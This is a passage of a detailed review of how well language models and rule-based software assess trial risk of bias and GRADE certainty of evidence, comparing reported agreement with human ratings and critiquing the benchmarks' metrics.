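The first tests with RoB 2 were discouraging. Pitre's team tested ChatGPT-4 on 157 trials from 34 Cochrane reviews and got a kappa between 0.11 and 0.17, depending on the prompt. *Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment* (Eisele-Metzger, Lieberum and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 2 on 100 trials, and the model's overall judgement matched Cochrane's for only 41. Claude 3 Opus, released a few days later, did about as badly.

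Other teams got better figures. Taneri reported a kappa of 0.51 for ChatGPT-4o (*Human Versus Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Rose, Bidonde and colleagues tested the same model with the original Cochrane tool (*Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*, 2025). Nagao and Kawakita compared three models on 180 obstetric trials, and ChatGPT-5 did best. Vidor and colleagues' small study of ROBUST-RCT, the simpler alternative to RoB 2, also tested four language models (*Assessment of Bias in Clinical Trials with LLMs Using ROBUST-RCT*, preprint). For non-randomised studies, Wang, Murad and Rajjo tested three models with ROBINS-I.

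Agreement in this table is for the overall judgement unless it says otherwise.

| Study | Model | Studies rated | Tool | Human ratings | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitre's team | ChatGPT-4 | 157 | RoB 2 | Cochrane reviews | Kappa 0.11 to 0.17 |
| Eisele-Metzger and colleagues | Claude 2 | 100 | RoB 2 | Cochrane reviews | 41%, kappa 0.22 |
| Eisele-Metzger and colleagues | Claude 3 Opus | 100 | RoB 2 | Cochrane reviews | 45%, kappa 0.19 |
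| Lai's team (2024) | GPT-4, Claude 2 | 30 | Modified original tool | Three experts | 84.5% and 89.5%, averaged over domains |
| Huang and colleagues (2025) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40 | RoB 2 | Three trained reviewers | 65% (effect of assignment), 70% (effect of adhering) |
| Rose and colleagues | ChatGPT-4o | 75 | Original tool | Cochrane reviews | 51%, kappa 0.22 |
| Taneri | ChatGPT-4o | 84 | RoB 2 | Cochrane reviews | 59%, kappa 0.51 |
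| Nagao and Kawakita | ChatGPT-5 | 180 | RoB 2 | Reviews in an obstetrics journal | 60% to 62%, kappa 0.36 to 0.40 |
| Nagao and Kawakita | ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 180 | RoB 2 | Reviews in an obstetrics journal | 45% and 43% |
| *Assessment of Bias in Clinical Trials with LLMs Using ROBUST-RCT* | Four models | 9 | ROBUST-RCT | Reviewers' consensus | Gwet's coefficient 0.46 to 0.69, single items |
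| Wang, Murad and Rajjo | Gemini, GPT, Claude | 171, non-randomised | ROBINS-I | Two teams that agreed | Gemini 40%, GPT 23%, Claude poor |

The same model can score very differently from study to study. ChatGPT-4o matched 59% of overall RoB 2 judgements in one study and 45% in another, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranged from 43% to 70%, so much of the variation must come from how the researchers ran their tests.

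### Different tools and different human ratings

Lai's team set the easiest test. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues point out that it used 30 trials from only three reviews and a modified version of the older tool, with two possible ratings and no overall judgement. Average agreement across domains also tends to be higher than agreement on the overall judgement, because a mistake in any one domain can make the overall judgement wrong. In Rose and colleagues' study, ChatGPT-4o agreed with Cochrane on randomisation for 79% of the trials, but on the overall judgement for only 51%.

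Measured agreement also depends on which human ratings are used for comparison. Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the same Claude 3.5 Sonnet answers with Cochrane's judgements and with those of their own three reviewers. Across the domains, average agreement was 65% with Cochrane and 74% with the reviewers. The gap was widest for selection of the reported result, where agreement was 74% with Cochrane and 94% with the reviewers. The model and the reviewers had read only the main article, whereas Cochrane's assessors could also look up protocols and registry entries. Giving people and software the same limited information is a fair way to test reading, but it leaves out the hardest part of judging that domain, which is checking the article against the protocol or registry entry.

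| Domain | ChatGPT-4o (Taneri) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Huang and colleagues, 2025) | ChatGPT-5 (Nagao and Kawakita) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomisation process | 73% | 85% | 76% |
| Deviations from the intended treatment (effect of assignment) | 44% | 65% | 69% |
| Missing outcome data | 51% | 84% | 80% |
| Measurement of the outcome | 58% | 76% | 76% |
| Selection of the reported result | 42% | 94% | 47% to 51% |

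Nagao and Kawakita think their models did badly on selective reporting because they couldn't check trial registries. That is probably part of the reason, but access alone may not be enough. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues gave Claude 2 a shortened protocol or registry entry for most trials, and kappa for selective reporting was still only 0.10. Sometimes the model didn't use a protocol it had, or didn't account for not having one.

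Inconsistent human ratings explain only some of the disagreement. Wang, Murad and Rajjo included only studies on which two human teams had given the same domain ratings, and the best model still matched just 40% of overall judgements. They also report a Gwet's coefficient of 0.67. The standard coefficient can't be higher than the raw percentage agreement, so theirs is presumably a weighted version that gives credit for near misses.

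Eisele-Metzger and colleagues also went back to the trial reports for all 18 domain judgements in which Claude 2 and Cochrane were two levels apart. In 16 of them, Cochrane had rated the risk high and Claude 2 had rated it low. The team agreed with Cochrane on six of the 18 and with Claude 2 on none. For the other 12, they would have chosen the middle level, "some concerns".

### A program that always gives the same answer

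Percentage agreement also depends on how common each rating is. Several of these studies published enough detail to calculate how often a program would have matched the human ratings if it had ignored the trials and always given the most common one.

| Test | Model's agreement | Agreement from always giving one rating |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, Rose and colleagues | 51% | 71% ("high") |
| ChatGPT-4o, Taneri | 59% | 62% ("some concerns") |
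| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, effect of assignment, Huang and colleagues (2025) | 65% | 75% ("some concerns") |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, effect of adhering, Huang and colleagues (2025) | 70% | 100% ("high") |

The models score lower every time than a program that always gives the same rating. They may still be useful, because the constant program would have a kappa of zero and could never tell a good trial from a bad one. But a score like 70% means almost nothing unless the reader also knows the mix of ratings.

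In Rose and colleagues' study, ChatGPT-4o rated 30 trials high risk, and Cochrane agreed on 28. But of the 53 trials Cochrane rated high risk, the model rated 12 low risk. A reviewer could reasonably give weight to the model's high-risk ratings, but not to its low-risk ones.

Taneri's article is less clear about whether ChatGPT-4o is too harsh or too lenient. According to its table, the model rated 40 trials high risk, Cochrane rated 27, and they shared 21, so the model would have caught 78% of Cochrane's high-risk trials. But the article reports a sensitivity of 53%, which is 21 out of 40, so either the table's labels or the calculation must be reversed. The sample is also lopsided, because 60 of the 84 trials came from a single review of exercise for Parkinson's disease.

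Rose and colleagues argue that even modest agreement between a program and a person could save work. Normally two people rate each trial and a third settles their disagreements. If the first two agree on 81% of trials, the highest figure they cite, then 100 trials take 219 human assessments. Replacing one of the two with ChatGPT-4o, at 51% agreement, cuts the total to 149. The arithmetic is right, but it measures only labour. A program that rated every trial "high" would cut the total further, to 129. Nobody rechecks a trial when the person and the program agree, so any mistake they share goes into the review.

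### Prompts

Longer instructions haven't reliably helped. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues gave Claude 2 detailed guidance from the RoB 2 manual, one domain at a time. A much shorter prompt raised agreement from 41% to 47%, but kappa fell from 0.22 to 0.19. Rose and colleagues tried a prompt that wrote out RoB 2's flowcharts and also asked ChatGPT to write a prompt itself. Their best prompt listed the original RoB tool's domains and explained how to combine them. It agreed with Cochrane on 10 of the 25 trials used to choose it.

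Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2025), in *Automated Risk-of-Bias Assessment of Randomized Controlled Trials*, used software called GEPA to write the prompts. One model answers practice questions, a second uses the mistakes to rewrite the prompt, and GEPA keeps versions that do well on different examples. The team gave it 30 examples for each domain of the original tool and tested the resulting prompts on 100 trials. GPT-5 Nano, with GPT-5 Mini as the second model, matched the published rating 80% of the time for random sequence generation but only 30% for incomplete outcome data. A pair of open models, Mistral Small 3.1 and GPT-oss-20b, scored 77% and 26% on the same domains.

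With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GEPA's prompts beat three handwritten ones by 30% to 40% on random sequence generation and selective reporting. Some of that gap may come from how the answers were scored. Two of the handwritten prompts asked for answers ranging from "definitely yes" to "definitely no", and Li and colleagues counted every "probably" as an unclear risk. Lai's team, which wrote those two prompts, scored answers only as low or high risk in its 2024 study, so a "probably yes" about a well-run trial would count as correct under Lai's scoring but wrong under Li's.

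### Memorised reviews

Cochrane reviews are online, so a model's training data may include the ratings it is tested against. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues tried to prevent recall by describing RoB 2's method without naming the tool. This is a fairly weak safeguard, because the trial report still identifies the trial. Rose and colleagues suggest that recall could explain why ChatGPT-4o did better on randomisation, which the reviews rate explicitly, than on overall risk, which they often don't rate explicitly. But randomisation is also the easiest domain for people to judge, so this pattern is weak evidence of recall. A cleaner test would use only ratings published after the model's training data ended.

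Repeating a test doesn't reveal this problem or any other consistent error. ChatGPT-4o gave the same overall judgement twice for 75% of the trials in Rose and colleagues' study. In the ROBINS-I study, Claude repeated its domain judgements 80% to 98% of the time, but they still often differed from those of the human teams.

### Leaving the flowcharts to code

RoB 2's algorithms are explicit, so a model could answer the signalling questions and ordinary code could work out the judgements. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes didn't follow the algorithm and tended towards "some concerns", so Huang and colleagues (2025) put its answers through the algorithm in Excel. For the effect of adhering to treatment, agreement with their reviewers on deviations from the intended treatment rose from 55% to 95%, but the reviewers had rated 19 of those 20 trials high risk, so answering "high" every time would also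 have scored 95%. Agreement on measurement of the outcome rose from 76% to 85%, and agreement on randomisation didn't change.

Code can't correct a model's wrong answers to the signalling questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 83% of these questions correctly, excluding two that rarely applied. In one case it found the sentence saying that a psychologist had generated the random list with Excel's RAND function, but still answered "no information" about whether the sequence was random. It also miscounted how many people had entered and finished trials, which led to wrong answers about missing data.

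*ROBOTO2* (Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues, 2025) describes a free web tool of the same name that splits a trial report into paragraphs, finds the three most relevant to each signalling question, and asks a model for an answer and a reason. The user can correct both, and code then applies the flowcharts to the answers.

The team tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo on 245 trials in children that experts had rated by hand. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best when given the whole paper, with a micro-F1 score of 0.71 out of 1, which accounts for both false and missed answers. The models often chose "no information" when the information was there. Two experts who used the risk-of-bias tool on another 20 papers agreed with each other only modestly (kappa 0.40), so the expert ratings were not a fully reliable standard either.

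### LogiMed-RoB

LogiMed-RoB (Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough check of whether models follow the tool's reasoning. This benchmark, from a different team than the one that tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, has 860 trials in two parts. The RoB 2 part covers 626 results from 201 trials. The other 659 trials have ratings from the original Cochrane tool, along with the sentences that human assessors quoted to support them.

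For RoB 2, the benchmark has three checks on whether a model's answers fit together:

- **Conditional questions:** Ten of the 22 signalling questions apply only after certain earlier answers. The model has to answer "not applicable" when its own earlier answers rule a question out, and only then.
- **Domain judgements:** The model's judgement for each domain has to match what the flowchart gives for the model's own answers.
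- **Overall judgement:** This has to match the worst domain judgement.

An assessment is consistent from end to end if it has no mismatches on any of the three checks. The last two columns show how often domain judgements matched the experts', first when the model made them and then when code derived them from the model's answers. The team reported these rates for eight of the ten models.

| Model | Conditional questions | Domain judgements | End to end | Accuracy, model's judgement | Accuracy, code's judgement |
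|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.88% | 87.6% | 45.13% | 67.9% | 70.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.9% | 83.9% | 38.4% | 64.2% | 69.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.2% | 79.2% | 29.9% | 61.2% | 66.2% |
| GPT 5.1 | 98.3% | 78.7% | 23.8% | 55.4% | 55.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 92.0% | 80.0% | 18.9% | 51.1% | 51.5% |
| Baichuan M3 | 94.0% | 72.6% | 11.6% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8% | 51.4% | 1.4% | 34.9% | 58.4% |
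| Llama 4 Maverick | 73.0% | 61.5% | 1.3% | 46.4% | 66.6% |
| Baichuan M2 | 85.9% | 56.9% | 0.8% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.2% | 60.1% | 0% | 36.8% | 57.7% |

Huang and colleagues (2026) call the drop from 98.88% to 45.13% catastrophic. It is a real weakness, but neither number measures whether the answers were correct. The first is how often Gemini 3.1 Pro skipped the right questions given its earlier answers. The second is how often its risk ratings matched the ones the RoB 2 algorithm would produce from its answers. A model that reported no problems in any trial and rated every trial low risk would score 100% on the second measure and often be wrong. There is also no human score for comparison. People using RoB 2 may override the algorithm if they give a reason, so careful experts wouldn't score 100%.

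Most of the drop comes from one domain, deviations from the intended treatment, where Gemini 3.1 Pro's judgements matched the flowcharts 58% of the time. In the other four domains, they matched 95%, 88%, 97% and 99% of the time. Multiplying the five rates gives about 47%, almost exactly how often all five judgements matched. Without the 58%, the product would be about 80%.

The scoring of that domain therefore matters a lot, and one of the paper's examples looks wrong. In a trial where patients and carers knew the assignments, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered that the trial context had caused no departures from treatment and that the analysis was suitable. It rated the domain low risk, as RoB 2 prescribes for those answers. The paper marks this as an error and gives "some concerns" as the correct result. If the scoring code has the same mistake, the 45% is too low, because unblinded trials like this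 are common. But the mistake may be only in the written explanation. For seven of the eight models, the code's judgements in this domain were closer to the experts' than the model's own judgements were, which would be surprising if the code's rule were badly wrong.

The benchmark's worst-domain rule also excludes RoB 2's option of rating a result high risk because of several lesser concerns. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated a trial high risk on this basis, with "some concerns" in four domains, and the benchmark counted the rating as a failure. The model had only two such mismatches, so they hardly affect the headline figure.

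### What enforcing the rules achieved

Huang and colleagues (2026) say that using code to enforce the rules raised accuracy by 2% to 24%, but their detailed results are more mixed. Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 32B gained 20 to 24 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the two Gemini models gained 3 to 5, while GPT 5.1 and DeepSeek V3.2 gained less than half a point. GPT 5.1's accuracy fell from 65% to 46% on deviations from the intended treatment.

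Using code to derive the judgements from the answers to the signalling questions keeps the two consistent, which removes the problem the benchmark was mainly built to detect. The best accuracy was still only 71%, so the remaining disagreement must come from the answers, the coded rules or the experts' ratings.

The paper also claims that strong models often reach the right judgement for the wrong reasons, meaning that the model's own judgement is correct but the flowchart, applied to the model's answers, gives a wrong one. The figures behind this claim conflict with the paper's other results. Gemini 3.1 Pro reportedly matched the flowcharts in 87.6% of its 2,769 domain judgements, which would leave about 340 mismatches, but the paper counts 805. That count would also make the model's own judgements about 17 points more accurate than the flowchart's, whereas the accuracy results put them 3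 points lower. The claim is hard to rely on until someone explains these differences.

### How errors accumulate

Even a very accurate model will often make a mistake somewhere in a long assessment. If it answers each of 22 questions correctly 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, the chance that all 22 are right is:

0.98²² ≈ 0.64

A model that is 95% accurate per question has a 32% chance of getting all 22 right. At 83%, about the accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the chance is under 2%. For a 90% chance, a model would need to be 99.5% accurate on each question.

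Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check on the ten conditional questions. At 98.88% accuracy per question, Gemini 3.1 Pro should handle all ten correctly in 89% of assessments, and it did. Llama 3.3 70B was predicted to do so in 2% of assessments but did so in none, perhaps because it failed the same question nearly every time.

Real errors aren't independent. One miscount of the people in a trial can produce three wrong answers about missing data. When errors cluster like this, more assessments have no errors at all than the formula predicts for the same average accuracy. Many errors also don't affect the judgement. Answering "no information" instead of "no" often leads to the same judgement, and a wrong answer to a question that doesn't apply can't change it.

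An assessor that makes random errors will rate good trials too harshly more often than it rates bad ones too leniently. A trial is rated low risk overall only if all five domains are rated low. If a model gets each domain right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, a truly low-risk trial has a 77% chance of keeping that rating. A trial with a serious flaw in one domain will be rated high risk overall as long as the model rates that domain correctly, whatever mistakes it makes on the others.

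### Are the models guessing?

The second part of LogiMed-RoB tests whether a model's evidence supports its rating. The models picked supporting sentences from an excerpt, and Huang and colleagues (2026) compared them with the human quotations, which came from two earlier benchmarks, RoBIn and RoBBR. The measure of overlap is:

overlap = sentences both chose / sentences either chose

A correct rating counted as a "blind guess" if the overlap between the sentences the model picked and those a human quoted was below 0.8. By that standard, 32% to 48% of all ratings were blind guesses. But the standard can count a correct rating with the right evidence as a guess. If a human quoted one sentence and the model picked that sentence and one more, the overlap is 0.5.

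Gemini 3 Flash's blind guess rate rises from 3.1% at a threshold of 0.1 to 46.5% at a threshold of 0.9. The model's answers are the same at both thresholds, and the rate rises only because the marking is stricter. The rise therefore doesn't support Huang and colleagues' (2026) interpretation that models fall back on what they learned in training when they lack evidence.

The quotations humans chose aren't always good evidence either. In a trial of treatments for a blistering skin disease, the quotation they chose to support a low risk of bias from missing data was about the plan to recruit 256 patients. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose two sentences that explained how the researchers had filled in missing data and which participants they had analysed. It gave the same rating with arguably better evidence, but the benchmark counts this as a blind guess. When the team gave one model only the human-chosen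 quotations, its accuracy fell from 64% to 61%. Chintalapati and colleagues also found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with the whole paper than with the passages their experts had marked.

Even when the overlap was at least 0.8, the models gave the wrong rating 19% to 40% of the time, and changing the threshold made little difference. In one case, the model and the human assessor both picked the sentence saying that a diabetes trial was unblinded, but the model rated the risk of bias as high and the human rated it as low. The model's rating was wrong because the trial counted cells in patients' blood, and knowing the treatment would hardly affect that count.

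### Newer models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since these tests, so the results probably understate what current systems can do. The best evidence of progress comes from Nagao and Kawakita, who tested each model on the same 180 trials with the same prompt. Overall agreement was 45% for ChatGPT-4o and at least 60% for ChatGPT-5. ChatGPT-5's kappa was 0.36 to 0.40, similar to the 0.36 that Gandhi and colleagues found between their human panel and published ratings, though the two studies used different trials.

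Further progress will be difficult to measure against single published ratings, because even a perfect model would score only about 70%, on a rough estimate from Gandhi's figures. A model that scores 62% could be nearly as good as this test can measure, or it could be reproducing the raters' habits.

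## Can software assign the GRADE rating?

Software can combine people's judgements about individual studies into a GRADE rating fairly reliably, but it does much worse when it makes those judgements itself. Some developers have trained programs on published grades, others have turned GRADE's guidance into decision rules, and more recently some have used language models to read the studies.

### EvidenceGRADEr

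EvidenceGRADEr, released in 2023, predicts the grade that Cochrane reviewers would give. *Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews* describes how Šuster, Baldwin and colleagues trained it on 13,440 bodies of evidence from 2,252 Cochrane reviews. They took the grades from summary-of-findings tables and the reasons for rating down from the footnotes. Reviewers word these reasons differently, so the team matched terms to GRADE domains by hand, for example "heterogeneity" to inconsistency.

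The team then discarded any case in which the levels deducted in the footnotes didn't account for the published grade. Most mismatches seemed to arise because the software had missed a reason for rating down. But this check could also remove cases where reviewers had rated down once for two borderline problems, so the remaining data may make GRADE look more like simple addition than it is.

The model's inputs were numbers such as the confidence interval and the count of participants, categories such as the medical area, and text from the review. Šuster's team scored its predictions with F1, which combines precision (the share of its "rate down" answers that matched the reviewers') and recall (the share of the reviewers' "rate down" decisions that it caught):

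F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 was 0.78 for risk of bias (precision 0.68, recall 0.92) and 0.75 for imprecision, but only 0.31 to 0.41 for the other three GRADE domains. Šuster and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to a shortage of examples, since reviewers seldom lower a rating for those reasons. Adding partly labelled examples raised F1 for publication bias from 0.02 to 0.39, which supports that explanation.

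However, F1, like percentage agreement, depends on how common each answer is. A program that always answered "rate down" would therefore score well on the common reasons for rating down, with an F1 of 2p / (1 + p), where p is the share of cases that reviewers rated down.

| GRADE domain | Share rated down | F1 from always answering "rate down" | EvidenceGRADEr | EvidenceGRADEr without the review's text |
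|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | 59% | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Imprecision | 55% | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Inconsistency | 16% | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Indirectness | 10% | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Publication bias | 5% | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.19 |

On this comparison, EvidenceGRADEr's two best domains look much weaker. It flagged nearly all the evidence that reviewers had rated down for risk of bias, but its precision and recall imply that it also flagged about six in ten of the cases that reviewers had not rated down. Its largest gains were in indirectness and publication bias.

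Most of those gains depended on the review's text, which included the abstract and the authors' conclusions. Reviewers write these after grading the evidence, and Cochrane abstracts often state the grade outright, so some of the gains may have come from text that already revealed the grade. Reviewers who want help before writing the review would have to use the version without text. Šuster and colleagues think that version could be useful in practice, but for risk of bias it scored lower than always answering "rate down".

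Another explanation for the poor result on inconsistency, simpler than rarity, is that the inputs did not include I² or the results of individual trials, so the model had no direct evidence of whether the trials disagreed. For imprecision, the inputs included the confidence interval but not the threshold the reviewers had used.

In a smaller test, the team also gave the model the reviewers' own risk-of-bias judgements for each trial. F1 for risk of bias rose only from 0.71 to 0.74. The model still had to predict how many flaws each review team would tolerate before rating down.

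For the overall grade, F1 averaged 0.49 across the four levels, compared with 0.13 for always answering "low". It rose to 0.74 when the team merged the grades into two groups (high or moderate, and low or very low). The model identified the full set of reasons correctly in only 29% of cases. When the team trained it on every medical area except mental health and tested it on that area, the four-level score fell from 0.49 to 0.43. The model also can't explain its ratings, so a reviewer who disagrees with one has no reasoning to check.

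### URSE

A program that applies written rules can show which rule produced a rating. *The Use of Bayesian Networks to Assess the Quality of Evidence* describes an early example, SAQAT, which dates from 2015. People complete a checklist about the evidence, and a statistical model turns their answers into a probability for each grade. The review *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development* reports that SAQAT's agreement with experts reached a kappa of 0.69.

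URSE automates more of the work. *Toward automating GRADE classification* (2025) compared URSE's ratings with human ratings from 115 Cochrane reviews. The ratings agreed 63.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.44. That matches the higher of the two kappas that Hartling and colleagues found between pairs of experienced reviewers, though those reviewers rated different evidence.

| What URSE assessed | Accuracy | F1 |
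|---|---|---|
| Imprecision, from the number of participants | 97% | 0.94 |
| Inconsistency, from I² | 90% | 0.90 |
| Risk of bias | 73% | 0.70 |
| Quality of the review's methods | 98% | 0.99 |

If one mistake is enough to make the overall rating wrong, and mistakes are independent, the accuracy figures predict how often the whole rating should be right:

0.97 × 0.90 × 0.73 × 0.98 ≈ 0.62

This is very close to the 63.2% that the developers observed. The match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that risk-of-bias judgements cause most of the errors. If those judgements were perfect, the same calculation would give 86%.

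URSE applies a simplified version of GRADE, which makes imprecision look closer to solved than it is. It counts participants, which is much easier than comparing a confidence interval with a threshold but can make the rating too high or too low. A count could miss the imprecision in the large blood-pressure trials, where the interval was too wide for some thresholds, and could wrongly mark down the tiny trials of exercise for knee pain, where the interval was narrow enough.

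I² has similar problems, since it can be very high even when nearly all the trials favour the treatment. *Misusing I2 for inconsistency, overlooking OIS for imprecision* (2026) recommends that reviewers inspect the forest plot to judge inconsistency and use the optimal information size to judge precision.

The last row of the table comes from AMSTAR, a checklist for judging how well researchers carried out a systematic review, and is not a GRADE domain. An excellent review can find only poor trials, so a high AMSTAR score is no reason for confidence in the treatment's effect. The reported results don't cover indirectness or publication bias. URSE's developers advise against fully automating GRADE because it relies on judgement and on understanding the context of the evidence.

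### Rules that start from human judgements

The highest agreement comes from a project that automated much less. Kamso, Whittle and colleagues (2026), in *a semi-automated approach facilitated the assessment of the certainty of evidence*, tested decision rules in two living network meta-analyses, which compare several treatments at once and are updated as new trials appear. They applied the rules only to direct comparisons, in which trials had tested two treatments against each other.

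Two people first rated how indirect each study was and settled their disagreements. The rules combined these ratings with each study's risk of bias and measures of how much the results varied to produce suggested judgements for three GRADE domains and an overall rating. Two raters could confirm or change these after looking at the forest plots.

The proposed ratings matched the raters' consensus in all 292 comparisons that had only one study. This was almost inevitable, because a single study has no other results to be inconsistent with, and its other ratings carry over unchanged. The 82 comparisons with at least two studies are more informative. The proposed overall rating matched the consensus in 96% of them, which means the raters changed about three.

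Raters who see a suggested answer may be inclined to accept it, so agreement would probably have been lower than 96% without the suggestion. The rules also left out imprecision and publication bias. Still, the result suggests that, in the domains the rules did cover, combining study-level judgements is much easier than rating the studies, which people had already done.

### GRADErater

The GRADE Working Group is now developing an official tool, GRADErater. Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *AI-enabled GRADE*, set out seven principles for it:

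- compliance with current GRADE guidance
- transparency
- human oversight
- the use of decision rules
- ease of use
- understandability
- continuous improvement

The team wrote rules for every GRADE domain, for both ordinary and network meta-analyses. It based them on official GRADE sources, and GRADE experts validated them. A first version is online, and the team is evaluating its rules and interface. It will then revise the tool, present it to the Working Group and seek formal approval. Later, the team plans to add generative AI features and versions in other languages, and to link the tool to GRADEpro, the Working Group's software for making summary-of-findings tables.

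Sousa-Pinto and colleagues describe a plan and don't report how often GRADErater agrees with human raters. Expert approval of the rules is evidence that they reflect the guidance, but doesn't show that they give sensible grades on real reviews.

Writing the rules also means settling questions that GRADE has deliberately left open, such as exactly when a problem is serious enough to lower the grade. Reviewers who use the rules will get the same answer from the same inputs, which they often don't now, but a cut-off may be wrong for a particular review question. Human reviewers are supposed to catch those cases, but they will only do so if they are willing to overrule an official tool.

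### Language models

Language models could do some of the reading that rule-based tools leave to people. *From Questions to Clinical Recommendations* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes Quicker, a system that takes a doctor's question, searches the literature, grades the evidence and produces a recommendation. To prepare the evidence for GRADE, a language model judges each trial's risk of bias and extracts its data.

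The team compared Quicker with human reviewers on 94 sets of evidence from guidelines on rheumatoid arthritis and kidney disease. The humans' risk-of-bias ratings were split fairly evenly between "not serious" and "serious". Quicker gave "serious" ratings more often and never gave "very serious", which lowers the certainty of evidence by two levels. Li and colleagues point out that the human reviewers used cut-offs suited to each question and considered other domains at the same time, and that the published guidelines didn't explain how. That is a reasonable explanation for Quicker's results, but any system that learns from published guidelines will have the same problem.

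In 41 cases the humans had explained why they rated down. Quicker was good at spotting problems with randomisation and blinding but much worse at spotting problems with missing data, and it never identified selective reporting.

It was also unreliable with numbers. It classified things like study design almost perfectly, but its precision on 332 numerical data points was only 71.56%. For an outcome such as death, a meta-analysis usually needs four numbers from each trial: the deaths and the total number of people in each of two groups. If each has a 71.56% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that all four are right is:

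0.7156⁴ ≈ 0.26

Real errors tend to cluster, so the true figure is probably better. But any mistake here changes the pooled estimate and its interval, so it can also affect the ratings for imprecision and inconsistency. When two rheumatologists extracted data with Quicker's help, their accuracy was about 80%, higher than without it.

In a test of the whole system on four questions, Quicker rated down for each domain separately, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it may have rated down too often. They consider this a useful precaution against overconfidence. But a grade that is too low could lead a guideline panel to weaken advice that most patients should follow.

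Quicker used DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o. Newer models would probably extract numbers more accurately, but they still couldn't grade evidence they haven't been given. *Brain AI Scientist* (2026), a system for brain-imaging research in psychiatry, prompts a model to rate all five GRADE domains from the text of one study alone. The model must label one of these domains, inconsistency, as low, moderate or high. Inconsistency refers to differences in results between studies, so none of these labels would be meaningful for a single study, and the output wouldn't be a GRADE rating even though it uses GRADE's terms.

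The Core GRADE authors are working on an AI instrument of their own. Guyatt (2026), in *GRADE Meets AI*, describes the goal as helping reviewers rather than replacing them. Reviewers would still have to specify a good deal, including:

- the question and the source of the baseline risk
- the threshold, and the minimal important difference (MID) for every outcome if that is the threshold
- whether an estimate is close enough to no effect to change the claim
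- the statistical model for the meta-analysis
- the share of high-risk studies that counts as dominating the evidence
- the subgroups to test, and which of them should benefit more

The instrument would have to justify its main decisions so that a person could check them. A better model might take over some tasks on this list, such as proposing a statistical model. Others, such as setting the MID, depend on what patients value, which a model can't find in the trial results.

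### Which inputs are numbers?

Every GRADE domain involves some judgement, but software can calculate or look up far more of the inputs for some domains than for others.

| GRADE domain | Inputs software can calculate or look up | Decisions that need judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Weight of high-risk studies, and how their results compare with the rest | Each study's rating, the cut-offs and the likely direction of bias |
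| Inconsistency | Each study's estimate and interval, I² | Whether the differences matter, and whether a subgroup explains them |
| Imprecision | Confidence interval, sample size, optimal information size | The threshold, and how serious the worst plausible result would be |
| Indirectness | Participants' ages, doses, length of follow-up | Whether a mismatch would change the effect |
| Publication bias | Study sizes, funders, funnel-plot tests | Whether missing studies are the likely explanation |

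A program can apply most of the guidance on imprecision once someone supplies the threshold. Indirectness is harder to automate because it can't be judged from a single number. A program can find that the trial participants were ten years younger than the patients in question, but deciding whether this matters requires knowledge of the disease and the treatment. The covid-19 antibody trials became very indirect evidence when the omicron variants emerged, but a program that used only the trial reports would have kept its earlier rating because the reports hadn't changed.

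Publication bias is hard to assess because the most important evidence is unpublished. Software can check whether all the trials are small and funded by companies, and it could search registries for trials that finished but never reported results. It would still have to judge whether the missing results could change the conclusion. Published grades are a poor test of that judgment, because a rating of "undetected" doesn't mean that no studies are missing. Reviewers rated down for publication bias in only 5% of EvidenceGRADEr's data, so a program that never rated down for it would agree with them 95% of the time.

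### Tests by outsiders

These tools have had little independent testing. *Automated tools for evidence quality assessment* (Huang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) searched ten databases up to February 2025 and found 20 studies of 12 tools. Half the tools needed human oversight, and there was limited evidence that the tools worked beyond their original setting. Nine of the studies were about RobotReviewer, which judges individual trials, and independent teams conducted several of those nine.

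Only three of the 12 tools dealt with a whole body of evidence: EvidenceGRADEr, GRADEpro and an unnamed program that predicts grades on a different scale. Each had one study, conducted by its own developers. Researchers used the language models in the review to assess risk of bias or the quality of reporting and methods, not GRADE certainty.

URSE, Quicker and the network meta-analysis rules were published after the search ended, but they don't fill the gap because their own developers ran all three tests. Kamso's team tested its rules in the same project it wrote them for. Quicker's comparison at least used other organisations' guidelines. *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* (2026) found that studies of language models in this field rarely reported safeguards that readers could verify.

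Reviewers who use such a tool should report how they used it, how its developers trained it and how well it performed, according to *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration*, the guide to the main reporting standard for systematic reviews.

### The GRADE Ontology

Even a good tool is hard to test or connect to other software if people use different words for the same judgement. The GRADE Working Group is therefore creating the GRADE Ontology, a list of about 86 terms. *GRADE concept paper 9*, by Whaley, Alper and colleagues, introduced it in 2025. Each term has a definition, advice on how to use it and a machine-readable code, such as GRADE:02004 for imprecision. A program could recognise that code whatever wording a review used, so developers like Šuster's team would no longer have to guess which domain a footnote referred to.

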